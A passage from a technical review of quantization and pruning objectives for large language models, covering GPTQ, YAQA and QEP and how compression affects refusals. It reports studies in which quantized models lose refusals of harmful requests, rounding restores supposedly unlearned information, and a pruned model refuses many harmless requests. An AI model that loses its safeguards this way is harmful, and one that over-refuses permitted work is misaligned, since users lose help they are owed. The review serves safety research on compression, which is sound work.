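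| GPTQ | 0.356 | 0.069 | 0.019 | 62.51 | 69.29 | 69.41 |
| GuidedQuant | 0.317 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 63.12 | 68.53 | 69.05 |
| YAQA | 0.241 | 0.044 | 0.013 | 64.32 | 69.31 | 69.78 |

YAQA lowers the divergence by about a third at every precision, but it clearly improves accuracy only at 2 bits. At 3 and 4 bits the differences are small, and GuidedQuant scores slightly below GPTQ.

The KL figures still show differences that task scores and perplexity miss. Tseng and colleagues note that Llama 1 7B and Llama 2 7B, which Meta trained separately, have similar perplexities (5.68 and 5.47) but a divergence of 0.197. By this rough comparison, every 2-bit model in the table is further from its original than Llama 2 is from Llama 1. Google's low-precision version of Gemma 3 12B, made with additional training, had a lower perplexity than the original (7.56 against 7.85), but its predictions diverged more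 from the original's than the YAQA version's did.

Other methods can provide some of YAQA's advantage. Tseng and colleagues also fine-tuned the still-unquantized parts of the network to compensate for the layers already quantized. This lowered the divergence of 2-bit GPTQ from 0.356 to 0.185, a larger improvement than changing the objective had produced. Doing both lowered it to 0.147. CBQ, which fits a sliding window of several transformer blocks, was slightly better than YAQA on Llama-2-7B at 4 bits, with a perplexity of 5.52 against 5.54, but worse at 2 bits, with 8.01 against 7.45.

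Tseng and colleagues also prove what they describe as the first end-to-end error bound for a quantization algorithm. The bound gets tighter as the Kronecker product aligns more closely in direction with the true Hessian. But it limits only the second-order error from changing one layer while all the others keep their original weights. They plot the agreement in direction only on a relative scale, so the size of the bound is unknown.

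### Correcting errors from earlier layers

GuidedQuant and YAQA use information about later layers. Arai and Ichikawa's *Quantization Error Propagation* (2025), or QEP, deals with errors that arrive from earlier ones. GPTQ's target is WX̂, where X̂ holds the layer's inputs in the quantized network. QEP's target is WX, the layer's output in the original network:

minimize ||WX − ŴX̂||².

Suppose a layer has a single weight of 1, and its input was 2 in the original network but is 1.6 in the quantized one. GPTQ aims for an output of 1.6. QEP aims for 2, which requires a weight of 1.25. With many tokens this becomes a regression, and before rounding the corrected weights are

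W + α W(X − X̂)X̂ᵀ(X̂X̂ᵀ)⁻¹.

The strength α runs from 0, for no correction, to 1. QEP can correct only the part of the inherited error that is predictable from the current inputs. It needs activations from both networks but no gradients. It is an improved local objective that still weights every direction of the layer's output equally.

According to the published figures that Guo collected, adding QEP to 3-bit GPTQ lowered the perplexity of Llama-2-7B from 10.881 to 7.898. QEP did better in 53 of 60 published comparisons and worse in the other seven, all at 2 bits.

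A correction can hurt because the inherited error and the new rounding error sometimes cancel. If an earlier layer has pushed an output up by 0.10 and rounding pushes it down by 0.09, the total error is 0.01. Removing the inherited part leaves an error of 0.09. Guo shows that, for a fixed input and rounding error, the correction changes the layer's squared error by

−α(2 − α)d + 2αc,

where d is the size of the correctable inherited error and c measures how far the new error offsets it. At half strength, the correction gets three quarters of the possible benefit, 0.75d, while the term that can do harm is only half as large. This may be why half strength works well in practice. In Guo's tests on two models with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits, it beat uncorrected rounding on every text and every sample of calibration data.

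Later work changes where the correction is applied and how strong it is. *Diagnostic-Driven Layer-Wise Compensation for Post-Training Quantization of Encoder-Decoder ASR Models* (2026) gives each layer of a speech-recognition model its own correction strength, whereas QEP uses one for the whole network. *LoaQ* (2025) argues that such corrections overlook the error already in the residual stream, which bypasses the layer. *Cross-Layer Error Compensation and Finite-Sample Feature-Statistics Matching for Extreme Low-Bit Quantization* (2026) keeps the rounding choices in all layers adjustable under a single objective, so that information about later layers can change the choices made in earlier ones.

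### Overfitting, memory and large errors

An output objective may fit quirks of its calibration text. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, warn that matching probabilities across the whole vocabulary on a small sample tends to overfit, because most of those tokens are very unlikely. Similarly, Guo found that correction strengths that lowered the full network's loss on the data used to select them did not reliably lower it on new text.

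YAQA seems less vulnerable to overfitting. Tseng and colleagues calibrated it on RedPajama, a large collection of mostly web text, and tested it on Wikipedia text. For a 2-bit version of the language model Qwen3 8B, the KL divergence fell from 0.227 with about 2,000 calibration sequences to 0.205 with 64,000. GPTQ's was 0.285 with 4,000. YAQA may overfit less because it reduces the calibration data to two matrices per layer, which leaves less room to memorize individual sequences. Another method, DiscQuant, uses gradient descent to minimize the KL divergence itself. On Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits, it reached 0.061, worse than GPTQ's 0.038 and YAQA's 0.029. A better objective evidently doesn't guarantee a better model, though it is unclear whether overfitting or a poor search caused DiscQuant's result.

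YAQA need not take long to run. Its 2,000-sequence run on Qwen3 8B took one GPU-hour, compared with 1.5 for GPTQ, although the full 64,000 sequences took 30. Memory is a more serious constraint than computing time. GPTQ can load one block at a time, whereas these methods need gradients from the end of the network. Kim and colleagues used six A100 GPUs for 2.7 hours to compute these gradients for Llama-2-70B. *OneComp* (2026) describes a compromise in which layer-wise quantization provides the starting point for more resource-intensive end-to-end fitting.

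The second-order formula also fails when errors are large, and it can fail badly where the original model is most confident. Suppose the model in the refusal example has a 99.9 percent chance of refusing, and an error lowers its score by 10. F is only about 0.001, so the formula predicts a divergence of 0.05. The exact value is 3.1, and the model now complies about 96 percent of the time. An objective based on the formula gives this prompt less than a two-hundredth of the weight of the prompt with a 62 percent chance of refusal. YAQA and GuidedQuant improved predictions most at 2 bits, where errors are largest, so the formula can guide rounding even when its estimate of the damage is wrong. But those results are averages over ordinary text, and they can't show whether confident refusals were preserved.

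Choosing better weights for the average doesn't solve the problem of rare prompts either. GuidedQuant gives more weight to tokens where the loss is sensitive, but mistakes on those tokens aren't necessarily more harmful. In speech recognition, *TARQ* (2026) deliberately reweights layer errors in favor of rare words. Wee and colleagues try to protect safety behavior such as refusals less directly, with a term that pushes the quantized model's predictions away from those of the model before fine-tuning.

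## The case for testing safety behavior directly

A model can start answering harmful requests without much change in its average layer error or KL divergence. People who want to protect safety behavior therefore argue that anyone who changes a model should send harmful requests to the finished version and count how many it refuses.

### Why an average can miss refusals

Harmful requests are rare in ordinary calibration text, and even within a refusal only a few tokens may matter. A language model chooses each token based on the text before it, so a reply that opens with "I cannot" usually goes on to refuse, and one that opens with "Sure" usually goes on to help. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the importance of the opening in a version of Mistral 7B pruned to make it safer. The pruned model predicted the text of harmful requests about as well as before, but it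 gave a much lower probability to the first token of a harmful answer.

A change big enough to reverse a decision could easily go unnoticed when divergence is averaged over many tokens. Suppose a changed model reads a 200-token reply and differs from the original only at the first token, where the divergence is 0.12, as in the earlier refusal example. The average divergence over the reply is then 0.0006. The best 4-bit model in Tseng and colleagues' comparison had an average divergence of 0.013, more than 20 times as large.

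The size of the error isn't enough to predict the outcome, either. In the refusal example, the model's refuse-minus-comply score was 0.5, and an error that lowered it by 1 made the model comply. If the score had been 5, the model would still have refused after the same error. The number of refusals a model loses therefore depends on how many requests lie close to its threshold, which neither average measures.

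In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) took Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, and either rounded its weights to 4 bits or added a little random noise to them. They sent each version requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts, and counted failures in three ways. Two separate models judged whether the answers were harmful, and a simpler test looked for standard refusal phrases at the start of each answer.

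| Version | Perplexity | General accuracy | Harmful, HarmBench judge | Harmful, Llama Guard 3 judge | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.28 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.03 | 65.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| Random noise | 10.43 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |

The 4-bit model has better perplexity than the noisy one and slightly better accuracy on 11 general tasks, but it fails more often on every safety measure. Anyone choosing between them on general performance would have picked the less safe model. When Liu and colleagues also rounded the activations to 4 bits, perplexity rose to 13.9, the same as in a model with more weight noise. The rounded model failed on 41 percent of requests by the refusal-phrase test, compared with 22 percent for this noisier model. This comparison is less clear-cut because the rounded model had also lost more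 general accuracy.

### Refusals in 51 versions of six models

Many engineers check a quantized model's quality first and test its safety later, if at all. Kadadekar examined whether good quality scores could ever justify skipping the safety tests. The study covers 51 versions of six models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. Six versions are baselines and 45 are quantized. Of the quantized versions, 34 use GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, at levels from about 8 bits per weight (Q8_0) down to between 2 and 3 (Q2_K). The other 11 have 4-bit weights, six made with GPTQ and five with AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization). AWQ uses calibration text to find the weights that matter most to a layer's output, and rescales them so that rounding does less damage.

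Kadadekar measured quality mainly with BERTScore, a text-similarity metric. A version counts as a "hidden danger" if its quality falls by no more than 2 percentage points while its refusal rate falls by at least 10. It is a near case if quality falls by up to 5 points. Nine versions were hidden dangers and one was a near case.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
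|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral 7B (near case) | GGUF Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

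Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions lost safety in a way that an ordinary quality check would have missed. Two more, both versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B, lost quality as well as safety, so the check would have caught them.

Refusal rates changed much less in the GGUF versions. They moved by at most 2.73 points, as judged by another language model, both in the 16 versions at Q5_K_M (between 5 and 6 bits) or above and in the six at Q4_K_M (between 4 and 5 bits). Kadadekar still rejected one of the Q4_K_M versions after the full set of safety checks. So storing weights in 4 to 5 bits doesn't have to destroy refusals. It isn't clear why AWQ and GPTQ did so much worse, but the GGUF models also ran in different software, which could account for part of the gap.

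Kadadekar also correlated quality with safety across the versions of each model, for 36 pairs of measures. In every pair, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. This doesn't show that the relationship truly reverses from one model to the next, because if each model's correlation had a random sign, all six models would agree only about 3 percent of the time. The result is also consistent with quality being a poor predictor of safety.

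The table is better evidence, though its refusal counts are less precise than they look. For one version of Mistral 7B, a count based on matching phrases and a count by the model judge, Gemma 3 12B, differed by 65 points. By the judge's count, no Q3_K_S version changed by more than 8.18 points, so the Llama version at that level would have fallen below the 10-point threshold. The largest losses appear with either method, since the judge also found changes of more than 50 points among the AWQ and GPTQ versions. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 89.9 percent of 11,470 answers, and using its labels didn't remove any version from the table. However, no people checked the labels, and the two language models could make the same mistakes.

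BERTScore may be a poor measure of quality here, since it seems unlikely that rounding a one-billion-parameter model to 4 bits made its writing 8 points better. More important for the dispute over objectives, BERTScore measures text similarity rather than layer error, and Kadadekar didn't report how well each layer matched the original or the KL divergence of the final predictions. The study therefore shows that a model can lose refusals while still producing good-looking text. It doesn't show that every method with a small layer error loses them, and it provides no evidence about models much larger than 7 billion parameters, long conversations or languages other than English.

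### Looking for the damage inside the model

If refusals depend on something identifiable in the activations, engineers might be able to check that instead of judging thousands of answers. The best-known candidate is the refusal direction. To find it, researchers average a model's activations at some layer over harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

r = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless).

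Chhabra and Khalili (2025) confirmed that this vector affects behavior in compressed versions of two Llama models in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Removing it from the activations made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. They then compared the vectors from before and after compression using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when perpendicular. Quantization to 8 bits or with AWQ left the similarity at 0.99 or higher, while pruning half the weights lowered it to between 0.34 and 0.90. They concluded that quantized models are safer than pruned ones because they keep the original refusal mechanism.

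Kadadekar's results count against that explanation. The similarity stayed above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ version, including those that had lost most of their refusals, and it had no detectable relationship to which versions were dangerous, possibly because cosine similarity ignores length. If every activation moved only half as far along the refusal direction, the similarity would still be 1, but many requests might no longer cross the threshold. A similarity of 0.97 also allows a perpendicular error a quarter as long as the vector itself.

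A model can also keep refusing harmful requests when its refusal direction changes. In one pruned version of Llama 2 7B, the direction's similarity to the original was only 0.35, but the model answered 17 percent of harmful requests, compared with 16 percent for the original. Part of that low similarity may come from the method, because Chhabra and Khalili chose the most effective direction in each model separately. In every pruned model with a similarity below 0.9, they took the direction from a different token position than in the original.

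Kadadekar tried three other probes. Changes in the model's uncertainty about its first token didn't separate dangerous versions from safe ones, and neither did changes in its confidence more generally. The last probe looked at "safety-associated" neurons, the 5 percent in each tested layer whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons had 1.39 times as much quantization error as the others, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But the ratio was about the same in dangerous and safe versions, so measuring it doesn't reveal which models will stop refusing.

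The wording of refusals was more informative. Safe models tend to open most refusals with the same few phrases, whereas the dangerous versions used more varied openings and wrote longer refusals. Kadadekar's Refusal Template Stability Index combines changes in four measures: the share of refusals with the most common opening, the proportion of distinct openings, the entropy of the openings, and average length. The index scales each change from 0 to 1 across the study's versions and weights it by how strongly it correlates with lost refusals. In the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, the share of refusals with the most common opening fell by 33.5 percentage points, refusals grew by 68 tokens on average, and the index was 0.43.

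With a cutoff of 0.10, the index flagged all ten hidden dangers and near cases for full safety testing and marked 23 of the 45 quantized versions as low risk. The result was the same when Kadadekar left out one version at a time and recalculated the weights. But the features and the cutoff were still chosen using these same versions, and the proportion of distinct openings alone caught nine of the ten. The index could save some of the work of judging the changed model's answers to harmful requests, but someone would still have to run the model on those requests to calculate it.

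### Evidence that quantization preserves safety

Several studies report better results for 4-bit models. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, tested AWQ and GPTQ on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and averaged their scores for ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness. Llama 3.2 1B scored 66.1 percent before quantization, 65.7 with AWQ and 63.7 with GPTQ. The 3-billion-parameter version's score rose from 63.2 to 66.6 percent with GPTQ. Both were among the models that lost the most refusals in Kadadekar's study.

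The two sets of results can both be right, because Lin and colleagues didn't test refusals. A model may correctly judge that an action is wrong and still help someone do it. Their overall scores also combine large changes in opposite directions across kinds of behavior, which can hide a loss just as averaging over prompts can. The 3-billion-parameter model's improvement came almost entirely from a 16-point rise in fairness, while privacy fell by 2.6 points.

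*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) conflicts more directly with the 68-point loss. Li and colleagues rounded Llama 3.2 1B to 4 bits with NF4, a common format whose grid suits bell-shaped weight distributions, and sent it 100 harmful prompts. The rounded model answered only 5 that the original had refused, and refused more than 5 that the original had answered. The studies used different quantizers, prompts and ways of counting, so it's hard to say which difference explains the conflict. Li and colleagues counted any reply containing words such as "illegal" or "dangerous" as a refusal, so an answer that helped the user but added such a warning would count as one.

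Different ways of quantizing the same model can also move safety results in opposite directions. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compared three quantized versions of Qwen3 4B with the original. On SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, the original complied with 14.7 percent. AWQ lowered this to 11.0 percent, while plain 4-bit rounding raised it to 19.0. With 300 prompts per test, the changes are only 11 and 13 answers, so neither is firm evidence on its own. The model with plain 4-bit rounding also went along with deceptive requests more often than the original, 53.7 percent of the time compared with 42.7, although its score for following detailed instructions fell by only a point.

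Agnihotri and colleagues found no such unevenness on multiple-choice questions, where general knowledge and ethical judgment declined by similar amounts. In their smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, plain 4-bit rounding raised compliance with unsafe requests from 56.7 to 77.6 percent, but it also turned 42 percent of replies into repetitive nonsense. The model may have seemed less safe partly because it could no longer write a recognizable refusal. In such a case, checking ordinary output would have been enough to stop the release.

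Reviews of earlier work also describe mixed results. *Silent Alarm* (2026) reports that compression can either strengthen or weaken a model's tendency to refuse, and cites a 2024 study by Hong and colleagues in which moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) calls the findings on post-training quantization inconclusive and notes that larger models behave more consistently across methods. This evidence undermines any general claim that quantization makes models unsafe, but an engineer releasing a particular model still has reason to test it, because the direction of the change seems hard to predict.

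### Pruning can remove refusals or add them

*Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision* (2025) cites earlier work that found quantization preserves trustworthiness more reliably than pruning at similar levels of compression, and Lin and colleagues reached the same conclusion. When they used SparseGPT to remove two weights from every group of four in Llama 3.1 8B, the model's overall score fell from 59.5 to 53.8 percent. Another pruning method, Wanda, reduced the same model's ethics score by 22 points but doubled its fairness score. Deleting half the weights probably didn't make the model twice as fair, so scores for badly damaged models may not mean what they usually do.

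The effect of pruning on refusals depends heavily on which weights are deleted. Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights. Wanda multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input on calibration text and deletes the weights with the lowest products, which contribute least to the layer's output. When Chhabra and Khalili removed half of Llama 2 7B's weights by magnitude, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 16 to 60 percent. With Wanda, the share was 17 percent, whether they calibrated on ordinary instructions or on harmful requests paired with refusals. This supports local methods, since Wanda takes account of each layer's output and preserved refusals well, but the test was simple and had only 100 prompts.

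Si and colleagues used pruning for the opposite purpose. They collected safe and unsafe answers from the model they were pruning and scored each weight roughly as Wanda does, using only the answer tokens. To find weights unusually important to the unsafe answers, they divided each weight's score on unsafe answers by its score on safe ones. They deleted these weights in stages, testing several sequences of deletions, and stopped after removing about 3 percent of the model's parameters.

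Pruning reduced Mistral 7B's share of unsafe answers from 22.8 to 1.2 percent. But the model also refused 46 percent of harmless requests, up from 22.7 percent, and its score for general usefulness fell from 8.07 to 7.13 out of 10. Larger models with 12 and 23 billion parameters showed the same pattern, with a smaller increase in unnecessary refusals. A safety test that used only harmful prompts would have shown only the improvement. The results also show that changing a small share of the weights can greatly alter how often a model refuses, in this case because the researchers chose the weights for that purpose.

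### How rounding can undo unlearning

Developers sometimes want a model to lose information, such as private data or dangerous knowledge. Unlearning methods adjust the weights until the model no longer produces that information. According to Wee and colleagues, a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues found that quantization could bring back up to 83 percent of the information a model had supposedly unlearned.

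Quantization can undo unlearning when unlearning changes each weight by less than the spacing of the quantization grid. Suppose the permitted values are multiples of 0.25, and unlearning moves a weight from 0.40 to 0.43. Both values round to 0.5, so quantization erases the change. If every weight moved by 0.03 and started at a random position between grid points, about 88 percent would round to their old values, and the other 12 percent would jump by a full step. These jumps keep the average change about right, so rounding won't always undo unlearning. But the whole change is now concentrated in a small and more or less arbitrary set of weights, and it may no longer suppress the information.

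Compensation of the kind GPTQ uses doesn't necessarily help. For example, a layer's output might be 1.00 before unlearning and 0.95 afterwards. If quantization usually causes errors of about 0.05, an output of 1.00 in the quantized model would look like a normal, acceptable error, even though it restores the original value exactly. A local objective penalizes the distance from the unlearned model regardless of direction, so it penalizes a move back toward the original and an equal move away from it equally.

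Safety training could be vulnerable for the same reason. Liu and colleagues describe it as a relatively small adjustment to a model already trained to predict text of every kind. If quantization errors are as large as that adjustment, some of the errors may cancel it. This explanation for lost refusals is plausible but not established. If it is right, quantized models should move back toward their behavior before safety training.

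### Building safety into the objective

The loss function that Wee and colleagues propose tries to prevent exactly that movement. Their method, contrastive alignment quantization (CAQ), uses the model before fine-tuning, with next-token probabilities p_PT, and after it, with probabilities p_FT. If the quantized model's probabilities are p_Q, the loss is

KL(p_FT ‖ p_Q) − α · KL(p_PT ‖ p_Q).

The first term pulls the quantized model toward the fine-tuned one, using the 500 tokens to which the fine-tuned model assigns the highest probabilities. The second pushes it away from the pretrained one, using the 500 tokens whose probabilities fine-tuning changed the most. Each term rescales the probabilities of its 500 tokens to add up to 1. The weight α is 0.75. CAQ searches for rotations and rescalings to apply before rounding, as the earlier method OSTQuant does, instead of adjusting the model's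 weights individually. It then uses GPTQ to round the result.

An example with two options shows the effect of the second term. Suppose the fine-tuned model refuses a request with probability 90 percent and the pretrained model with probability 30 percent. Ordinary KL divergence is about 0.037 both for a quantized model that refuses with probability 80 percent and for one that refuses with probability 96.2 percent. The new loss is much lower for the second model, at −1.23 compared with −0.40 for the first. It is also lower than the −0.77 that a perfect match to the fine-tuned model would get. In this example the loss keeps falling as the probability of refusal approaches 100 percent, so minimizing it can push a model past the behavior it is supposed to preserve.

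The version of the loss with α = 1 and the whole vocabulary is not always lowest when the quantized and fine-tuned models match exactly, although Wee and colleagues state that it is. In the same example, the perfect match has a loss of −1.03, while the 96.2 percent model has a lower loss of −1.65. In their experiments, that version raised the perplexity of LLaMA 3.1 8B to about 69,000. Restricting the second term to the 500 most-changed tokens kept perplexity at 8.43, so much of the method's stability in practice comes from this restriction.

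The main results use 4-bit weights and activations, which is a demanding setting. The safety measure, SafetyBench, has 11,435 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as illegal activities, health and privacy.

| LLaMA 3.1 8B | Perplexity | Accuracy on 11 general tasks | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.14 | 67.2% | 50.3% |
| After fine-tuning | 7.23 | 68.0% | 62.6% |
| Quantized with GPTQ alone | 60.80 | 36.5% | 36.6% |
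| Quantized with OSTQuant | 8.29 | 65.3% | 57.5% |
| Quantized with CAQ | 8.41 | 65.5% | 60.1% |

CAQ recovers about half of the safety score that OSTQuant loses, but its perplexity is slightly worse. When Wee and colleagues tried ordinary objectives in the same framework, squared error gave a SafetyBench score of 57.2 and full KL divergence gave 58.0, so matching the output made little difference to this measure.

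The results don't show that quantization damages safety in particular. With the objective OSTQuant uses, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 5.5 points, slightly more than the 5.1-point fall on SafetyBench. General accuracy also fell with CAQ, from 68.0 to 65.5 percent on the 11 tasks. A model that has lost some knowledge will get some safety questions wrong because of that loss. However, CAQ improves the SafetyBench score without a matching improvement on MMLU, which suggests that its second term has some effect specific to safety.

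That effect may be smaller than the score of 60.1 suggests, because 60.1 was the best result among the settings of α that Wee and colleagues tried on this benchmark. The neighboring settings gave 58.1 and 59.0. On Qwen2 7B, CAQ scored 66.8 and OSTQuant 66.5. The calibration text was 128 samples from Wikipedia, with no harmful requests, so the second term protects whatever fine-tuning changed on encyclopedia text, which may include tone and formatting as well as safety.

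The Qwen3 results suggest that choosing the right answer to a safety question differs from refusing a harmful request. Wee and colleagues tested Qwen2 7B's responses to harmful prompts, and CAQ did better there than the other quantization methods, but most of their evidence comes from multiple-choice questions.

*Q-resafe* (2025) describes a patch for models that lost safety through quantization, while *Q-realign* (2026) uses quantization itself to restore safety lost during earlier fine-tuning. The second method takes less than 40 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card. A model quantized this way should refuse more than the fine-tuned model it came from, so matching that model closely would be the wrong goal.

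## Do layer errors grow, cancel or get absorbed?

Fitting a network one layer at a time can only work if the leftover errors stay small on their way to the output. Each transformer block inherits an error from the blocks before it and adds one of its own. If e is the inherited error in the residual stream and d is the error in the block's own output, the squared error after the block is

‖e + d‖² = ‖e‖² + ‖d‖² + 2e·d.

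Suppose e has length 4 and d has length 3. The total error has length 7 if e and d point the same way, 5 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are opposite. d also depends on e, because the block computes its output from an input that already contains e. A block absorbs an error when its response to the inaccurate input partly cancels that error.

### Fitting larger pieces of a pruned network

*Rethinking Pruning Large Language Models* (2024) tested whether lower accumulated error makes a better model. It removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B and compared four ways of fitting the rest to 256 samples of C4 web text.

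Layer-wise fitting, which SparseGPT already does, fits each weight matrix separately. Block-wise fitting, like BRECQ, uses gradient descent to adjust all the weights left in a transformer block after pruning together. It tries to match what the original block would output given the pruned network's activations, so it doesn't correct error inherited from earlier blocks. Global propagation instead tries to match the block's output in the original network, much as QEP does for quantization. Cross-block fitting, like CBQ, uses a sliding window of two neighboring blocks.

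The table gives the results with SparseGPT. The error is the normalized squared error measured after the final block on the calibration text. Perplexity is an average over three collections of text, and accuracy is an average over seven tasks.

| Fitting method | Final error | Perplexity | Accuracy | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 7.71 | 60.0% | – |
| Layer-wise | 2.86 | 9.67 | 55.5% | 3.9 GB |
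| Block-wise | 1.24 | 9.06 | 54.8% | 5.7 GB |
| Block-wise, global propagation | 0.48 | 8.86 | 54.9% | 5.7 GB |
| Cross-block, global propagation | 0.37 | 8.99 | 55.1% | 10.6 GB |

Block-wise fitting with global propagation cut the final error by 83 percent, but it removed only 41 percent of the rise in perplexity and didn't improve accuracy. Cross-block fitting lowered the error further, but perplexity got worse. Better fitting helped much more after a cruder pruning method, which deletes the smallest weights. In that case, block-wise fitting with global propagation lowered perplexity from 30.25 to 9.14 and raised accuracy from 46.9 to 54.7 percent.

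The reversal at the end looks like overfitting. Cross-block fitting reduced the error on the calibration text but raised it from 2.30 to 2.53 on Wikipedia text. It also raised the error from 1.99 to 2.31 on C4 text that the fitting hadn't used, so the difference between Wikipedia and web pages can't fully explain the increase. Even before this step, the error on new C4 text was about four times the error on the calibration samples. For the much smaller OPT model with 125 million parameters, cross-block fitting lowered the error on new text too. A larger model has more weights to adjust to the same roughly 262,000 tokens.

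One remedy was to generate more calibration text with the original LLaMA-7B. Each sample began with a random token. The next four tokens were the model's most likely predictions, and the rest were sampled from its predicted distribution. Adding more of this text lowered the error on Wikipedia text and the perplexity, even though some of the samples were program code. It isn't clear whether the text helped because it resembled the model's training data or because there was more of it.

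*A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) also found that fitting larger pieces works better. In LLaMA-3-8B with two of every four weights removed, fitting each matrix separately gave a perplexity of 19.2, while fitting half a block at a time gave 10.7. Fitting groups that mixed attention and MLP matrices gave 12.1. The paper concludes that the fitted piece needs to include a nonlinear function. But each mixed group contained two or three matrices, so part of the gain may come from fitting more weights together.

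### Weight error and activation error

*EvoPress* (2024) reports cases in which compressed models with a lower sum of layer errors performed worse than models with a higher sum. Overfitting can cause this, but it can also happen whenever equal errors do more damage in one layer than in another.

In Dewage and colleagues' 3,808 measurements of attention matrices, weight error typically explained only about 4 percent of the variation in damage among 3-bit matrices of the same type (a median R² of 0.044). This isn't a direct test of activation matching, because weight error doesn't account for the layer's inputs. The R² is also low partly because the error hardly varied between layers in ten of the 36 combinations of model and matrix type.

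Oddly, the only R² above 0.5 comes from one of these ten, the value matrices of LLaMA-1-7B. Differences in error this small could hardly cause large differences in damage. More likely, error and damage both depend on something else that changes from layer to layer.

For value matrices, weighting the errors by the size of the inputs raised the median R² from 0.06 to 0.20, and R² was above 0.4 in four of the nine models. Dewage and colleagues suggest that the weighting works for value matrices because errors in them affect the attention layer's output almost linearly, while errors in query and key matrices first pass through a softmax. The two medians aren't quite comparable, because Dewage and colleagues used the logarithm of the weighted error but not of the unweighted one.

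Activation error predicts performance loss much better when researchers measure it in the complete quantized network, where it includes error inherited from earlier layers. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of quantized models that differed in only one respect. The model with the lower relative activation error also kept more of its original performance in 98 percent of the pairs that differed in the number of bits, and in 87 to 89 percent of those that differed in the quantization method.

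For models of different sizes, the answer depended on how the error was summarized. Agreement was about 88 percent with the error in a typical channel (one entry of the activation vector), but only 48 percent, no better than chance, with the total squared error divided by the total squared activation. A few channels with very large values can dominate such totals. Local objectives also minimize a total of this kind, although minimizing it never requires comparing models of different sizes.

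### How later layers absorb errors

To see how an error changes as it passes through the network, Jing and colleagues added random noise to only one layer's output. They then measured the relative error, the length of the error divided by the length of the activation, after each later layer. In LLaMA-2-7B, they made the noise 1 percent as long as the activation to match the effect of pruning. The error grew when the noise entered at an early layer and shrank by the end of the network when it entered at a middle or late layer, though results could differ considerably between layers only a few positions apart.

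An error can shrink relative to the residual stream even if no layer removes any of it, because the stream's norm usually grows with depth while the error's length may stay constant. The angle between the original and the disturbed activation can shrink for the same reason.

Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, measured these effects separately for real quantization errors. They rounded the weights in the 64 blocks of Qwen3-32B to a 4-bit format without calibration, which lowered average accuracy on six benchmarks by only 0.43 percentage points. New errors tended to oppose those inherited from earlier blocks, which offset 63 percent of the relative error the blocks would otherwise have added. The growing length of the residual stream offset another 18 percent.

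A network with random weights had almost no such opposition. Rounding its weights produced the same relative weight error as in the trained network, about 9.5 percent, but the error vector at the end of the network was 5.5 times as long. The protection therefore develops during training. It also doesn't depend much on the quantizer. Chen and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in the smaller Qwen3-4B with GPTQ, AWQ and plain rounding.

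They also tested whether the opposition causes the slower growth. In blocks 17 to 48, they rotated each new error to be perpendicular to the inherited one, keeping its length the same. The final relative error rose to 2.94 times its former value. Reversing the opposing errors raised it to 8.41 times, and both changes sharply increased the KL divergence from the original model.

An error in a block's output has two sources. Write F for the original block and F̂ for the rounded one, h for the original input and ĥ for the inaccurate one. Then

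F̂(ĥ) − F(h) = [F̂(h) − F(h)] + [F̂(ĥ) − F̂(h)].

The first bracket is the effect of rounding the weights, and the second is the block's response to its inaccurate input. The two were of similar size in Qwen3-32B, but the response accounted for 99.9 percent of the cancellation. The cancellation therefore comes almost entirely from blocks absorbing the errors in their input, rather than from rounding in one layer happening to make up for rounding in another.

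Even after absorption, the final error averaged about a quarter of the activation's length across three kinds of text. Much of this error has little effect on the predictions because the last matrix compares the activation with one fixed vector for each token. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most of a random change in direction does not affect any single comparison. The activation entering this matrix rotated by 12.5 degrees on average, but its angle to a token's vector changed by only 0.16 degrees. Even so, the quantized model's top prediction for the next token differed from the original's at 8 to 13 percent of positions.

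### Where absorption fails

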